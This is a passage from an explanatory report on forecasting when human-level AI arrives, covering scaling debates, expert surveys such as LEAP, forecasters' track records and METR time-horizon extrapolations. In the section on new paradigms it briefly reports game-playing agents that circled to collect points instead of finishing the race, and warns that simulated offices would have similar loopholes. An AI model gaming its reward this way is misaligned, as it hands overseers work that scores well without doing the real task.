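His critics reply that the model could write an explanation of each idea using concepts it has already learned, then build on that explanation. Reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations it can use. They also doubt that most work requires this much learning, because few subjects are entirely new to a model trained on so much of what people have written.

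The experiment would be expensive because it would require training a large model from scratch on filtered text. Results from 2026 partly support both sides. Preserving a model's earlier reasoning greatly raised its ARC-AGI-3 scores, as the critics would expect. But each of those games uses a handful of rules, far fewer than the thousands of interdependent ideas in a profession.

Insiders have been more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Amodei said continual learning was probably "not as difficult as it seems", and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, most visible progress has come from better notes and longer contexts, so Douglas's prediction looks too optimistic unless a company has solved the problem privately.

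*A Bear Case*, a LessWrong post from the time of Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.5, argues that none of the known ways of improving models will lead to AGI. It still expects progress to continue, so higher benchmark scores alone can't refute it. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train also improve at unfamiliar tasks, reasoning about causes, and long problems with many steps.

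Scores have risen rapidly on the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on freelance projects that no program can grade. Even allowing for better test conditions, this rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that models improve only where a computer can check the answer.

### If a new paradigm is needed

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in a 2026 essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, that human-level AI could still come early even if the sceptics are right that language models can't get there. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. By this rule, the median wait is another nine years for an idea as important as transformers, which appeared nine years ago, and 16 years for one as important as modern deep learning, which dates from about 2010.

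A simple formula gives nearly the same figures as Alexander's. If the last breakthrough came *a* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*). For an idea as big as the transformer, the chance is 25% within three years (3/12), 50% within nine (9/18) and about 31% by the end of 2030 (4/13). For an idea as big as deep learning, the chance by the end of 2030 is 20% (4/20). The formula also gives a 10% chance that the next transformer-sized idea takes more than 81 years.

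Companies would still have to turn the idea into a working system. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up and already have the computing power now. He adds that companies will look hardest for a new paradigm once the old one stops improving, so the new one would probably continue the trend from about where language models stalled. Extrapolating from language models could then give roughly the right date even if they never reach human level.

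The weakest part of the argument is probably the assumption that only one idea is missing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" remain. If human-level AI needed two ideas as big as the transformer, and researchers could look for both independently, the chance of having both by the end of 2030 would fall from 31% to about 9%. If the second idea depended on the first, the chance would be lower still.

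A new design may also need more than computing power. World models are short of data, and a system that learns from experience needs somewhere realistic to practise. In its early days, OpenAI trained agents to race boats in a video game, and the agents drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing. A simulated office would have similar loopholes, and its designers might not notice them until the agent started work at a real firm.

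Alexander considers his estimate cautious because many more people now work on AI than when the transformer appeared, and AI can increasingly help them. The funding supports his view, since AMI Labs and Silver's company each raised at least $1 billion in 2026, as did World Labs, another start-up that builds world models. OpenAI has also hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures.

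Some people combine doubts about current models with a fairly early date. Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that firms get little value from AI outside programming because models lack the necessary abilities. He rejects slow adoption of new technology as the explanation, because skilled immigrants fit into the economy at once. He still expects true AGI within a decade or two.

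### Surveys on whether scaling is enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers (475 respondents, according to TechSpot) for a report published in March 2025. About 76% thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, a result that Fortune (2025) presented as support for LeCun. More than 60% also thought that human-like reasoning would require symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and concepts, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

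No newer survey of similar size seems to have repeated the question, and the answers predate all of the 2026 results. The question's wording also limits what the answers can show, because a researcher who expects the transformer to succeed once it has a lasting memory could reasonably say that scaling alone won't be enough. The survey is therefore evidence against simply enlarging today's systems, but it provides little evidence about the other candidates or about dates.

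The answer about symbolic methods is less of a problem for language models than it sounds. AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, combined a language model with software that checks each step of a proof by explicit logical rules.

### Which design suits which level

The entries below are judgements about how well each design suits the two levels.

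| Design | Professional level | 15-year-old level |
|---|---|---|
| Today's design, scaled up | Strongest for reaching most occupations early | Weak, because it forgets or relies on notes |
| Today's design with lasting memory | Strongest for reaching 99% of occupations | Strongest for an early date |
| Learning mainly from experience | Slow, because it must acquire each profession's knowledge | Closest in principle, but needs a discovery |
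| World models | Most useful for design, video and other spatial work | Could help with vision and planning |
| Successor designed by AI | Could be strong, but has to wait for better AI researchers | Same |

Language models learn from text most of what a professional learns from books, with little extra work for each occupation. A system that learned only from experience would have to discover accounting by keeping accounts, or become a good enough learner to study it from books. Such a system might learn as well as a teenager years before it could do a bookkeeper's job, while a language model could do much of that job before it could learn as well as a teenager.

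These designs may merge. Reinforcement learning already gives language models some experience of their own, and they may form world models without a separate component. In 2022, researchers trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found a representation of the board inside the network. But a later study found that a transformer that gave almost perfect directions around New York had an internal map full of impossible streets. For a forecaster, whether the resulting system continues the trend in language models' scores matters more than what people call it.

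### The earliest of several routes

Human-level AI arrives as soon as any one of these routes succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives today's design a 35% chance of reaching human level by the end of 2030, the same design with a new kind of memory 15%, and all other designs together 5%. If the forecaster treats the routes as independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.65 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 52%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 48%. Adding the three chances would give 55%, which is too high because it double-counts cases in which more than one route succeeds.

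The table extends the example, again with invented chances for each route:

| By the end of | Today's design | With a new kind of memory | All other designs | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 35% | 15% | 5% | 48% |
| 2035 | 50% | 35% | 20% | 74% |
| 2040 | 55% | 50% | 35% | 85% |

The earliest median for any single route is 2035, but the combined median is around mid-2031. A forecaster who considers only the most likely route will therefore give a date that is too late.

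In practice the routes aren't independent, because they all need chips, electricity and investors. Suppose there is a 60% chance that these remain plentiful, and that no route can succeed by the end of 2030 otherwise. To keep each route's overall chance the same, the three routes must have chances of 58%, 25% and 8% when resources are plentiful. At least one then succeeds in 71% of those cases, which is 43% of all cases, down from 48% if the routes were independent. If the two less likely routes could succeed only when today's design did too, the combined chance would be 35%, the same as for today's design alone.

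The failure of one route can also make the others more likely to succeed. If language models stalled, money and researchers would move to the alternatives. The combined chance could then rise above 48%, up to 55% if no two routes ever succeeded together.

If human-level AI arrives early, it will probably come from something close to today's design, which already has the data, computing power and engineers. For a rival design to do it, someone would have to invent it, scale it up and fix its faults within a few years. In the independent version of the example, if human-level AI exists by the end of 2030, there is a 74% chance (35/47.5) that today's design has reached human level.

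This advantage disappears if human-level AI hasn't arrived by 2030. Over the following five years, today's design would have a 23% chance of success (15/65) and the design with a new kind of memory 24% (20/85). All other designs together would have 16% (15/95), about three times their chance in the years to 2030. Trends in language models' scores are therefore a better guide to whether human-level AI will arrive by 2030 than to when it will arrive after that.

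## Comparing published medians and their record

Published medians for human-level AI run from about 2027 to the 2050s. Each reflects the forecaster's choices about the definition, the remaining gaps and the architecture. Before using one, a reader needs to know which event it refers to, how old it is, and how well the same forecaster did on questions that now have answers.

### The LEAP panel

The most thorough recent survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since mid-2025. Every month, the institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters.

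For the eighth wave of its survey, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It is compared with human performance in 2025, and AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the panelists agree that it exists.

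The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

A headline might say that experts expect AGI by 2050, but that is a conditional median. Multiplying each chance by 80% gives the overall forecast:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
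|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the experts' unconditional median is roughly halfway between 2050 and 2065, near 2057. The correction depends heavily on the 80% chance of arrival this century. At 90%, the median would be about 2053, and at 70%, about 2063. If the superforecasters' dates are spread out like the experts', their unconditional median is about 2054.

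This calculation treats the panel as one person, although the institute took the median answer to each question separately. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

LEAP's event would probably come later than a laboratory AI that matches the median professional, because LEAP's system has to beat much better workers, a company has to sell it, and the panelists have to be convinced. LEAP does allow the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, but that probably doesn't lower the bar enough to offset the other requirements. A median date for professional-level AI should therefore be earlier than LEAP's, perhaps by several years.

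The vote is an awkward part of the definition because LEAP is a three-year project, so panelists who gave a date in the 2050s had to imagine a poll that will probably never take place. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* also found an error in how it presented a question that asked what the panel would later say rather than what will happen. The institute corrected the error.

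The eighth wave also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040. Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament had already written out many of the arguments, which Hadshar summarises in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Those who expected AGI sooner pointed to recent progress, the chance that larger models would keep improving predictably, and arms races. Those who expected it later thought that it would need new breakthroughs, that training data would run short, or that the last part of the work would be the hardest. They also mentioned recessions and deliberate slowdowns. Both groups cited war, which could speed up research or interrupt it.

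### Other current forecasts

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people make forecasts and gain or lose points for accuracy. In January 2026, its median date for the first general AI system was November 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026). Alexander writes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that such a system must pass a Turing test, answer expert-level questions on any subject, pass programming interviews, explain its choices and assemble a Lego set, which makes this partly a forecast about robots.

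Alexander gave a personal forecast in *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. Company leaders have been less exact. According to 80,000 Hours, in early 2025 Hassabis thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Amodei thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two or three years. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the company knew how to build AGI but gave no year.

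The report *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 300 works and gives a plausible window for AGI. The annual State of AI Report (2026), published on 8 October, makes nine predictions for the following year, one of which reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The newest forecast in the table is the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), posted in November.

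| Forecaster | Date made | Event | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Early 2025 | "Country of geniuses in a data centre" | None given | 2027–2028 |
| Hassabis | Early 2025 | AGI, no exact definition | None given | 2028–2030 |
| Negele and colleagues | December 2025 | AI matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work | None given | 2030–2040, or earlier |
| Metaculus | January 2026 | First general AI system, including the Lego test | November 2033 | None given |
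| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 overall | 2039–2065 (middle 50%, if before 2100) |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047 if before 2100 | None given |
| Alexander | June 2026 | AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 2027–2045 (middle 50%) |
| State of AI Report | October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | None given | 2027 |
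| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Around the end of 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028, depending on the author |

Every row except the last predates the results of November 2026, so by December it was already out of date in that respect. The leaders gave their dates nearly two years ago.

The gap between Alexander's 2034 and LEAP's 2057 is too wide for differing definitions to explain. Alexander separately gave a median of under four years for the step from AI that can do 90% of knowledge work to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. Adding the two medians is only a rough method, but it suggests that Alexander would expect AI to meet a far higher bar than LEAP's by about 2038. Most of the roughly two decades between that date and 2057 must reflect real disagreement about AI.

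These nine forecasts are also not fully independent. Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's earlier ones, partly because he agrees more broadly with Lifland's worldview. The project has since moved to much earlier dates, so Alexander's median would presumably move too. Negele and colleagues based their window partly on existing surveys and models. Averaging the nine forecasts would therefore count some opinions two or three times.

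### How the dates moved from 2023 to 2026

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks 15 forecasters, including Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. Most have published at least two dated forecasts of when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch admits that some of the forecasts match this event only loosely.

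Between 2023 and early 2025, most of the 15 moved to earlier dates. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved to later dates, and only one person moved earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. The Metaculus median for the general AI system was 2040 in October 2022, July 2031 at the start of 2025 and November 2033 a year later.

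80,000 Hours connects the first half of this cycle to the reasoning models of late 2024. These models were so much better at mathematics and code that many people expected the improvement to spread to less orderly tasks, such as booking a flight or organising an event, but it mostly didn't. Analysts also worked out that more than two-thirds of the gain came from giving models longer to think, which is expensive to repeat. Opinion shifted again in February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released much better coding agents on the same day.

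AI progress was steadier than the forecasts. On Epoch AI's combined benchmark index, 2025 models stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024, even as forecasters grew more pessimistic. 80,000 Hours suspects that opinion swung too far towards calm by October 2025, then too far back towards urgency in February 2026.

FutureSearch also points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. Anyone who expects to name an earlier date next spring already has a reason to name it now. The one exception is that a median drifts later as time passes without human-level AI. The imaginary forecaster in the first section gave a 10% chance of human-level AI in 2027. If 2027 passes without it, the other possibilities all become a little more likely, and the median moves from the end of 2031 to about mid-2033, even without bad news. But few people gave 2025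 much of a chance, so this effect explains little of that year's shift.

### Forecasts that have come due

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who also sits on the LEAP panel, was the only person in FutureSearch's tracker whose forecast moved earlier during 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in October, including his own.

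| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming contest benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

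Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were already more optimistic than most. Overall, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward. LEAP's experts were much closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Todd credits AI with solving one in September 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. At a constant annual chance, the experts' 60% works out to only about 6% a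 year. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

LEAP's panelists also expected time horizons to grow too slowly. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes these figures. When the April survey opened, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. Todd dates this result to April, so the panelists' error was partly about what models could already do.

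Todd gives two reasons for his early errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would slow partway back to its earlier rate. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. When a score is low, steady progress tends to double it repeatedly, so if a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in one period, an equal period starting at 10% is more likely to take it to 20% than to 12%.

Over the past 18 months, forecasters underestimated what AI could do but were about right on its economic effects. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and none have appeared.

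### Predictions that came too early

By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions. Only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The others included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code.

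The fourth and oldest miss dates from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training as radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. But the number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. The Ledger graded Hinton on employment, though his prediction was mainly about ability, and a hospital can keep its radiologists even when software reads some scans better than they do.

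These results are compatible with Todd's. The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, but that prediction is still far more accurate than one that was 28 years too cautious. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so Amodei was right about where they were heading but expected it too soon. The Ledger also selects the most publicized predictions, which are more likely than most to be extreme.

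The State of AI Report has a longer record. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions since 2018. Only two of the ten predictions for 2025–26 were hits. The overall success rate of 48% is weak evidence about "AGI 2027", one of the report's nine new predictions, because most of the earlier ones concerned company deals, regulations and single research results. The prediction also doesn't define AGI, so the editors will have to decide next year what they meant. Another of the nine would be more useful evidence about human-level AI. It describes an agent that, after a month of working for customers, fails half as often at unfamiliar tasks without any upgrade to the model, which would be a clear case of continual learning.

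### Whether the record carries over

Forecasters who have underestimated progress on benchmarks for 18 months may well be underestimating progress toward human-level AI too, but the size of the correction is unknown. LEAP's overall median of 2057 was about 31 years away when the panelists answered. If progress took half as long as they expected, an arbitrary factor, the median would fall in late 2041. On time horizon, the experts expected to wait about eight months for a level that METR reported in 18 days, a factor of 14. Dividing the 31 years by 14 would give 2028. One result from a few weeks is too little evidence for a correction over decades, but the record contains no better factor.

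The misses Todd cites mostly concern the same models over the same 18 months, so they are not independent evidence. One mistaken assumption about the trend could have caused nearly all of them.

Surveys of AI researchers show that a good forecasting record can turn bad within a few years. In 2016 they estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay. When Alexander checked, six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, about the split that well-judged medians should produce. Researchers answered the same questions in 2022 and did very badly. Nine milestones came early and none late, and some had already happened before the survey. Within three months, ChatGPT met five more, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

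Alexander's explanation is that people choose a distance that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical forecast moved three years later. Platt's Law, a joke named after the writer Charles Platt, is that human-level AI is always about 30 years away. LEAP's corrected median fits the joke almost exactly. This is a reason to ask whether panelists worked out their dates from the evidence, though it doesn't make the median wrong.

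Benchmarks also measure something narrower than human-level AI. Patel said the models of 2025 were becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists predicted but more useful only as fast as the pessimists predicted. A forecaster can predict every mathematics score correctly and still misjudge how long a model will take to learn a firm's habits. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check anyone's calibration against. The nearest substitutes are forecasts about paid work, such as revenue or success on freelance projects. Revenue forecasts have mostly been too low, which gives some support to earlier dates.

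### Who makes the forecasts

Superforecasters earned the title mainly on political and economic questions that settle within a year or so. Hadshar cautions that there is little evidence that their skill extends to technology or distant dates. In the 2022 tournament, their median for an easier event than LEAP's was 2060, while the experts' was 2046. Their answers to a later survey were inconsistent, as about 26% gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years. Still, superforecasters seem willing to learn, since LEAP's raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

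Named forecasters tend to know the technology better, but they are self-selected. People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to spend their careers forecasting it, and someone who thinks it is 60 years away has little reason to publish a new date every quarter. Trackers such as FutureSearch's will therefore lean towards early dates, even if every forecaster they include is honest and careful.

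Company leaders can see unreleased models, but they also need investors. One reader of Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* compared relying on their dates to asking tobacco executives whether tobacco is safe. Todd's scoring suggests a smaller correction. If events take one to three times as long as the leaders predict, Amodei's two to three years from early 2025 become two to nine years, or 2027 to 2034, and Hassabis's three to five years become three to fifteen, or 2028 to 2040. This calculation applies a rule about six-month predictions over a decade, so the later ends of the ranges are little more than guesses.

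Sceptics also have reputations to protect. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct and predicts no AGI in 2026 or 2027. He chose and graded the predictions himself, as Todd did with his own. Predicting that AGI won't arrive in a given year is also usually safe. Even Alexander, whose median is 2034, gives a 75% chance that it won't arrive by 2027.

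Forecasters now disagree sharply about the near future. Suppose one gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's view, and another gives 2%, a guess at what LEAP's distant median implies. If it hasn't arrived by then, that would be only mild evidence for the later dates, because an observer who had trusted both forecasters equally should trust the second about twice as much as the first (98% ÷ 50%). If it has arrived, the observer should trust the first 25 times as much as the second (50% ÷ 2%).

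## Extrapolating measured progress

Extrapolation tries to get a date, with as little opinion as possible, from measurements that forecasters can agree on even when they disagree about dates. The forecaster picks a measure that researchers have recorded for several years, fits a trend to the best models' results, decides which value counts as human level, and extends the trend to that value to get a date. The forecaster then estimates how many months each doubtful step could move the date and widens the range around it to match. Fitting and extending the trend takes an afternoon. Most of the disagreement is about which value counts as human level, because that can't be read off the measurements.

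### Rating AI by an expert's time

In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed replacing the single threshold for AGI with a scale of time. A one-minute AGI would beat most human experts on most cognitive tasks if the experts had a minute for each, and a one-month AGI would beat them if they had a month. The time limit applies only to the experts. Ngo guessed that AI was then at about one second and that this time would grow tenfold every year and a half. That is a doubling every 5.4 months, which is close to later measurements for software.

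One reader, who had helped design a new kind of laser range-finder, objected that two tasks of the same length can be very different. A person might take a month to summarise a 10,000-page book or to work out how a strange new instrument behaves. The reader expected AI to be able to summarise the book soon, but thought language models would never be able to work out the instrument. Ngo replied that he expected one-month tasks to become possible closer together in time than people would otherwise think, but not all at once.

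METR applied a similar idea in 2025. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to finish each task as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. A model makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate against task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve crosses 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

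METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) measures tasks by length because agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the AI works, and agents usually finish several times faster. The AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its own horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

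### How fast horizons have grown

GPT-2, released in 2019, could do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5 could do tasks of around three hours, by the reckoning of the newsletter Understanding AI. The rate of growth depends on the starting year and on the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares doubling times before and after METR revised its collection:

| Models released | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
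|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR rounds the 196 days up to seven months. The middle row is a reason for caution. Its two figures are based on mostly the same models, and the change in tasks alone probably accounts for most of the difference between them.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's newest results, on a harder collection of tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

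Even people close to the data have extrapolated too cautiously. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours, about a working week. By March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, 2026).

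### From a horizon to a date

Suppose the professional level corresponds to an 80% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The last exact 80% measurement, from May 2026, is 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The target is 54 times as long, or about 5.7 doublings away. Reaching it would take 23 months at four months per doubling, or 40 months at seven. A working year of 2,000 hours is 9.3 doublings away.

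The November reading gives a later starting point, but press accounts omit its success rate. METR's headline figures are usually 50% horizons, so the lower half of this table assumes the November reading is too, and dates it to GPT-6 Astra's release in September.

| Starting point | Target | 4 months per doubling | 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 h 6 min at 80%, May 2026 | Working month | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
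| 3 h 6 min at 80%, May 2026 | Working year | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
| About 40 h at 50%, September 2026 | Working month | Spring 2027 | Late 2027 |
| About 40 h at 50%, September 2026 | Working year | Summer 2028 | Around the end of 2029 |

The dates in the lower rows are one to two years earlier mainly because they are based on a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon had doubled once between May and September, it would have been about six hours, 2.7 doublings short of 40 hours.

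Requiring 99% reliability would delay the date much more. On the kind of curve METR fits, the gap between the 50% and 99% horizons, measured in doublings, is 3.3 times the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then have a 99% horizon of about five minutes. This figure is only an extrapolation from the curve, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because a few broken tasks could change them completely. But if they grow at the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, as METR expects, moving from 80% to 99% adds about six doublings, or two to three and a half years. Few professionals would deliver a month-long project acceptably 99 times out of 100, so 80% may be nearer the human standard for long work.

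### Which horizon a professional has

Nobody knows whether the target time horizon should be a month, a year or some other length. METR's human testers come to each task with no background, so METR compares a two-hour horizon to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time. The AI Futures Project used time horizons to forecast when AI could replace a leading company's programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call the unknown target a huge weakness of the method and are not sure that any finite horizon would be enough.

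A one-month horizon may be more than many jobs require. A bookkeeper's year consists mostly of short tasks, and METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. An AI with a horizon of a day or two might be able to keep the books if it remembered what it had learned about the firm. But even a month could be too short for the work of an engineer who spends a year debugging a complicated system in which every repair uncovers a new fault.

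People's success rates also fall as tasks get longer. If a model's success rate falls more slowly than people's, the model does better than people on all tasks beyond some length. Its horizon *relative to people* is then infinite, although METR's curve still gives a finite number of hours. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argued that Claude 4.5 had basically caught up with people on this slope, but warned that the estimates are noisy and preferred to extrapolate the horizon itself.

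### Clean tasks and real work

METR's standard tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can score the result. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

The November update added open-ended tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, citing MIT Technology Review. These failures are consistent with the low success rates on the Remote Labor Index. They are also a reason not to read "a working week" as a week of anyone's ordinary work.

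The largest reported gap comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI with the horizons predicted from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the predicted horizon was 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Naam's figures imply real horizons of roughly 12 minutes and 9 minutes. A working month is 9.7 doublings from 12 minutes, so starting in October 2026, the same arithmetic gives a date between early 2030 and mid-2032. Naam thinks even that pace is too fast, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict.

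Naam answers the objection that some real requests are impossible. Suppose, for illustration, that nobody could do 15% of them. An AI would then have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its measured horizon would be very short even if it were as good as the staff. METR avoids much of this problem by using tasks that people have finished. A fair comparison needs a human success rate on the companies' own requests. Until someone publishes one, the factor of 33 is better treated as an upper estimate of the gap than as a correction to apply in full.

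Horizons also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer, but at very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A horizon 100 times shorter than the one for software is 6.6 doublings behind, or two to four years. If the definition of human-level AI requires it to be able to do 99% of remote occupations, the date therefore depends on the slowest fields, while the best-known trend is for software, one of the fastest.

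### Running out of long tasks

A test can't measure a horizon much longer than its longest tasks. The revised collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so it needed longer tasks by November. Paying several experts to spend a month on each task would be slow and expensive, so the tests may keep falling behind the models.

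METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, reran the analysis without treating human completion times as exact. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that doubles the length of every task doubles every model's horizon and doesn't affect the growth rate. That rate could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

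Equal ratios may not be equal amounts of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, and found that it hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models passed 30 minutes some time ago and the doublings have not slowed since, so this finding gives no reason to expect a slowdown now.

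### The Epoch Capabilities Index

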